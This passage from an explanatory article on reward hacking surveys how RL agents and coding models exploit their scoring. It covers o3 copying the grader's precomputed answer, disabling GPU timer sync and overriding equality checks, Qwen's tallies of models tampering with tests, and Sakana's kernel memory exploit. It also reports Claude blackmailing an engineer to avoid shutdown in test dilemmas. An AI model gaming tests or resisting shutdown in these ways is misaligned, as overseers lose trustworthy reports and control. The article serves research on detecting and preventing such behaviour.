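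The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. Both teams also exploited the simulator's physics. Agents could move by applying a force to themselves even when they were off the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box, hold on to it, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Some hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them through the outer walls. Some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

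Every layout used the same physics code, so these tricks worked wherever the agents could reach a box or a ramp. Randomizing friction or mass might have disrupted the launches, but probably not the box riding, which depended on the rule for how agents moved.

A targeted fix worked better against another exploit. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, and Baker and his co-workers prevented this by penalizing agents that left the playing area. The hiders also learned to counter box riding by locking the boxes in place before the seekers could use them, though the physics flaw that made box riding possible remained.

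### The boat that circled for points

The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race, an exploit that did not require faulty physics. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the case for OpenAI in 2016, report that the boat kept returning to the same three targets, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course.

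Sticky actions or a random start would probably not have stopped this objective exploit. An agent that steers the boat by what is on the screen can correct a late turn and return to the lagoon, where the targets are still worth the same points.

Machado and his co-workers note that Atari agents can also get stuck repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would see as the aim of the game. Their sticky actions do not change the scoring, and the researchers acknowledge that a high score does not necessarily mean progress in AI.

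## Varied tests for language models trained to write code

A language model that writes software can get a high score for the wrong reasons, just as an Atari agent can. A program scores the model's code, usually by running tests, and developers can vary those tests much as they vary game levels. But unlike a game-playing agent, which can only press buttons, a coding model can often read and edit the files that determine its score.

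### How tests become a reward

Alibaba's Qwen team describes a typical set-up in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Each task starts from a real bug fix on GitHub. A program separates the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the faulty code. The task is usable only if the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. The model reads a description of the problem, edits the code, and receives the reward if the tests pass.

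Tests check a program on particular inputs. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all possible inputs. If the tests use n inputs drawn independently at random, the program passes them all with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A program that recognizes only three known inputs and returns their answers has an ε close to 1, so it will almost certainly fail the first fresh test. But a program that is wrong on 1 percent of inputs passes 100 random tests about 37 percent of the time, and it takes about 300 tests to bring that below 5 percent. Randomized tests are therefore good at exposing memorized answers but much worse at exposing rare errors. The formula also assumes that the program can't interfere with the tests.

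### Ways to pass without solving the task

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, gives several examples of such interference by OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor (GPU), and the grader compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3's program skipped the calculation, searched the running grader for the answer the grader had already computed, and returned that.

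The program also switched off the instruction that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. Because a GPU works separately from the main processor, the timer then stopped too early, and the program appeared almost infinitely fast. In other tasks, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or replaced the function that graded solutions with one that always reported success.

New random inputs would not have stopped the answer-copying program, because the grader would have calculated the new answers and the program would have copied those too. According to its comments, the program does the real calculation whenever it can't find the grader's answer.

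METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on a set of software tasks called HCAST. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which may have made the function easier to bypass. But those tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software, so the visible scoring code may not explain the whole difference.

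The Qwen team made two narrow fixes and then measured how often one of its own models tried such tricks. It deleted later changes from each project's stored history, since these could reveal the official repair, and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review then sorted the model's attempts by behaviour. The model passed the tests in 60 percent of all attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
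|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the repair to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

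The Qwen team takes the low pass rates as a sign that its fixes had made the known leaks less useful. That is plausible, but a model may also be more likely to cheat on problems it can't solve, which would lower the pass rate even if cheating helped. When the model retrieved an existing solution, the pass rate was still 12 points above average. The team concludes that fixes made before training are not enough, because a better model may find shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

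### What hidden tests reveal

Developers can also keep some tests hidden from the model to detect failures that the visible tests miss. In one set of ten training runs in *hacktrace* (2026), seven ended with a model that passed the visible tests at least 90 percent of the time but passed all the tests less than 2 percent of the time.

A gap between results on visible and hidden tests doesn't prove that a model cheated, since an honest program may be wrong on the harder cases. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which shows models up to three tests per problem and hides the rest, makes this point and therefore uses a separate monitor to check each solution for values copied from the visible tests or answers written directly into the code. Honest and hacking runs can have similar gaps. *hacktrace* classifies one run with a gap of 25 percentage points as honest and another with a gap of 33 points as hacking.

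*EvilGenie* (2025) compared hidden tests with two other ways of detecting exploits by coding agents, which were having a language model judge the solutions and checking for edited test files. Hidden tests improved detection only minimally. However, the comparison covered only catching exploits after they had happened, and hidden tests can still help during training. If they decide the reward, a program that merely contains the answers to the visible tests earns nothing, so training does not reinforce it.

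If a hidden test never changes, a model that attempts the same problem many times in training could still settle on incorrect code that happens to pass it, much as a lucky policy keeps its advantage when the simulator settings are drawn only once. Testing each attempt on new random inputs would prevent this, provided the developers can reliably calculate the right answers.

### Sakana's patched grader

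*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that uses language models to rewrite working programs as CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia GPUs. The original programs came from KernelBench, a set of 250 neural network operations written with PyTorch, a standard programming library.

The system first translated each operation into a working kernel, and then tried to make it faster by repeating a cycle:

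1. It showed the language models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest.
2. The models proposed four new kernels.
3. The grader compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and rejected kernels whose answers differed too much.
4. It timed the correct kernels and stored them for later rounds.

The score was the speed-up, PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. Lange and his co-workers reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of the 250 operations. The median speed-up among those 186 was 1.52, and a few operations had speed-ups above 50.

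Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm Sakana AI's claims, according to an update of February 24, 2025 to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. A Twitter user helped trace the problem to a memory exploit that the system had found in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. An exploit of this general type is possible if the grader calculates the right answer first and leaves it in memory, because a kernel can then return that answer without doing any work.

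Sakana responded with a point fix, changing the evaluation code to remove such loopholes. According to a headline in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said preliminary results showed a gain closer to 10 to 100 percent than 100-fold.

The amended paper still reports at least a 50-fold speed-up for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, a grid of numbers that are all zero except along one diagonal. That result came from a different flaw that the patch did not fix.

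### What the varied tests added

Later in 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana ran a newer version of the system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). When they excluded the nearly 90 tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49. If both figures are plain averages over tasks, the flawed tasks averaged a speed-up of about 5.

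They excluded diagonal multiplication, among other tasks. Multiplying an N-by-N diagonal matrix by an N-by-M matrix only requires scaling each row, which takes N × M multiplications. An ordinary matrix multiplication takes N² × M, most of them by zero. The new kernel used the shortcut and ran 51 times faster than the benchmark's PyTorch code, which didn't. It gives the right answer for any input, so no random test would reject it. Calling this an exploit is a little harsh, since a programmer might welcome the faster code, but the high score is due more to the slow original code than to a clever kernel.

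Another kernel ran 124 times faster than PyTorch on a task that ended with a softmax, a calculation that turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. For a number x in the list, the proportion is eˣ divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole list. In this task, each list had only one number, so the result was

eˣ / eˣ = 1,

whatever x was. The kernel wrote 1 directly into the code, which made all the earlier steps irrelevant. Random inputs would not catch this either, because the correct output really is the same for every input.

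Both kernels behave like objective exploits. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore came from removing tasks, and should not count as a success for varied tests. Variation did help identify some of the flawed tasks. The researchers redrew the inputs and the network's weights, and excluded any task whose output hardly changed. But most of the exclusions were made because a language model had judged the original PyTorch code inefficient.

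The same paper introduces robust-kbench, the benchmark that contains these varied tests. KernelBench tested each kernel with a single input configuration. Robust-kbench uses several input shapes and several sets of starting values, and measures running time in more than one way. A kernel that works only for one set of weights or one matrix size should now fail. On these tasks, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch when running a network, with smaller gains for the calculations used for training.

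Lange and his co-workers checked that kernels were correct under varied conditions, but chose the fastest using only one input shape. They then timed the winners on shapes the search had not used. The kernels lost some of their speed advantage on two simple operations but kept it on a more complex one. They were correct under varied conditions because the search required that, but it did not require them to stay fast when conditions changed.

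The 3.13 and 1.49 figures come from a new run with newer language models, so they don't show how many of the original 186 speed-ups survived. Finding out would require running the old kernels through the new tests. The patch did remove the memory exploit, and excluding flawed tasks did more to correct the average than varying the inputs could have, so this isn't simply a case of a failed patch followed by successful variation.

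Agents continued to exploit the old KernelBench tasks. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 59 of them and used a language model to look for exploits afterwards. With one set-up, GPT-5.2's kernels appeared to run 5.34 times as fast as PyTorch, but removing suspect kernels reduced the figure to 2.85. Some kernels ignored their input and returned a stored answer, which fresh inputs would usually expose. Agents that found an exploit tended to reuse it in later attempts.

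The researchers also told a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, not to cheat. Exploits fell in two set-ups but rose in two others, and the total rose from 97 to 126. METR had similar results with o3, which still cheated in most runs of one task when told not to.

### Patches that keep up with the model

When one patch isn't enough, developers can keep adding new ones during training. The Qwen team did this with a monitor that compared the record of each attempt with a list of known shortcuts, such as searching for the original fix online. An attempt that matched the list lost some of its reward. After each stretch of training, another model inspected recent attempts and added any new shortcuts to the list.

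The table gives averages over three benchmarks of software repairs.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by about 8 points, while the pass rate without known shortcuts rose by 20. A developer who looked only at the total pass rate would have preferred the model that cheated more.

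This is the strongest result here for any remedy, and it came from what is in effect a growing list of fixes for single exploits. The result's weakness is that the same monitor was used to train the model and to classify attempts as cheating. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor couldn't recognize, it would appear in the table as an honest success. METR warns that punishing detected exploits may teach a model to hide them, and suggests using a monitor to find the flaw and then correcting the scoring code. The Qwen team's comparison can't show whether its model had started to hide exploits.

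In a different experiment, the Qwen team compared ways of grading web pages. Judges that looked only at the code and static screenshots gave higher marks to longer code, so the model learned to write longer and longer code. A third judge graded a recording of the page in use, for which one program planned clicks and other actions and a second carried them out in a real browser. Training with this judge produced better pages without the growth in length. Like Charles Ofria's final remedy for his digital organisms, this judge measured behaviour directly.

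Varied benchmarks can also reveal that a patch is needed. While Poolside was training a coding model, the model's score on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark jumped by 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, so the team suspected an exploit. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the cause was easy to find and fix, but also describes other exploits, including one in which the model searched the web for reference solutions.

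Few studies directly compare patched graders with varied tests. None of these studies trained one copy of a model with a patched grader and another with randomized tests, then compared the two in the same new settings. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment meant to answer several questions, including whether removing the easy exploits stops a model from learning the difficult ones.

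### Training on cases that resemble the test

METR speculates that training models to follow their users' intentions in more diverse environments might be enough to eliminate exploits of automatic scoring. The best evidence on diverse training concerns a different kind of bad behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models could do something unethical to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

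Their first remedy was to train Claude on many similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. They also tried a much less similar set of conversations, in which a user faced a dilemma and Claude gave advice. Sizes in the table are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Bad behaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
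| Similar dilemmas, good actions with better reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

On the test dilemmas, training on advice matched 28 times as much training on similar dilemmas. The difference was clearer in a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour, where the model trained on advice did best overall and training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

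In training on similar dilemmas, the number of scenarios mattered less than how they varied. The training used thousands of different scenarios, so it was not a point fix in the narrow sense, but they all had the same structure, like CoinRun levels with different monsters and a coin that is always at the right-hand end.

The successful training differs from domain randomization in other respects. The researchers did not draw the advice conversations from a random distribution that included the test. Claude also learned from the conversations by imitating good answers, so it had no score to exploit. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of bad behaviour rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. This suggests that the reasoning in the answers accounted for much of the improvement,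 and that training on conversations unlike the test would not have been enough by itself.

Another of their experiments comes closer to varied conditions. They took reinforcement learning tasks in which users made harmful requests, kept the requests the same, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that were of no use for the task. Models trained on a mix that included these altered tasks improved slightly faster on the test dilemmas. As in Jakobi's method, the researchers varied features that the right behaviour should not depend on.

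Kutasov and his co-workers say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its reward when the training tasks encourage it. The results support using diverse training to encourage good conduct in general, but they don't show that it would have prevented the faulty kernels or the edited tests.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested could behave well in the test and differently elsewhere, as Ofria's organisms did when they stopped copying themselves during the test. Language models may be able to detect a test from more than a fixed set of inputs, because their training data may have described the test or the situation may look artificial.

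In the Qwen team's 2026 figures, about 9 percent of attempts involved writing the repair to suit the grader, which gives some indication of how often coding models take the grader into account. This is weaker than evidence that a model changes its behaviour when it believes nobody is testing it, because every attempt took place in training, always with a grader.

Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the models couldn't have recognized them from reading about them. The models could still have recognized the situations as contrived. The researchers think that Claude often treated a dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the instructions called it something other than Claude. A test that always used the same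 name would have given a misleading result. Varying such details takes little effort and shows how much they matter.

It is less clear whether more realistic tests help. METR told o3 that one of its tasks would help scientists with research that had real consequences, and the model still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR acknowledges that o3 could probably detect that the scenario was contrived, and might act differently if the stakes seemed real. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that models also exploited the evaluation in GSO, a benchmark of realistic programming tasks. Realistic tasks evidently don't prevent exploits, but neither result shows whether recognizing a test changed the models' behavior. To find out, researchers would have to give a model the same task with and without signs of a test, and compare how often it cheated.
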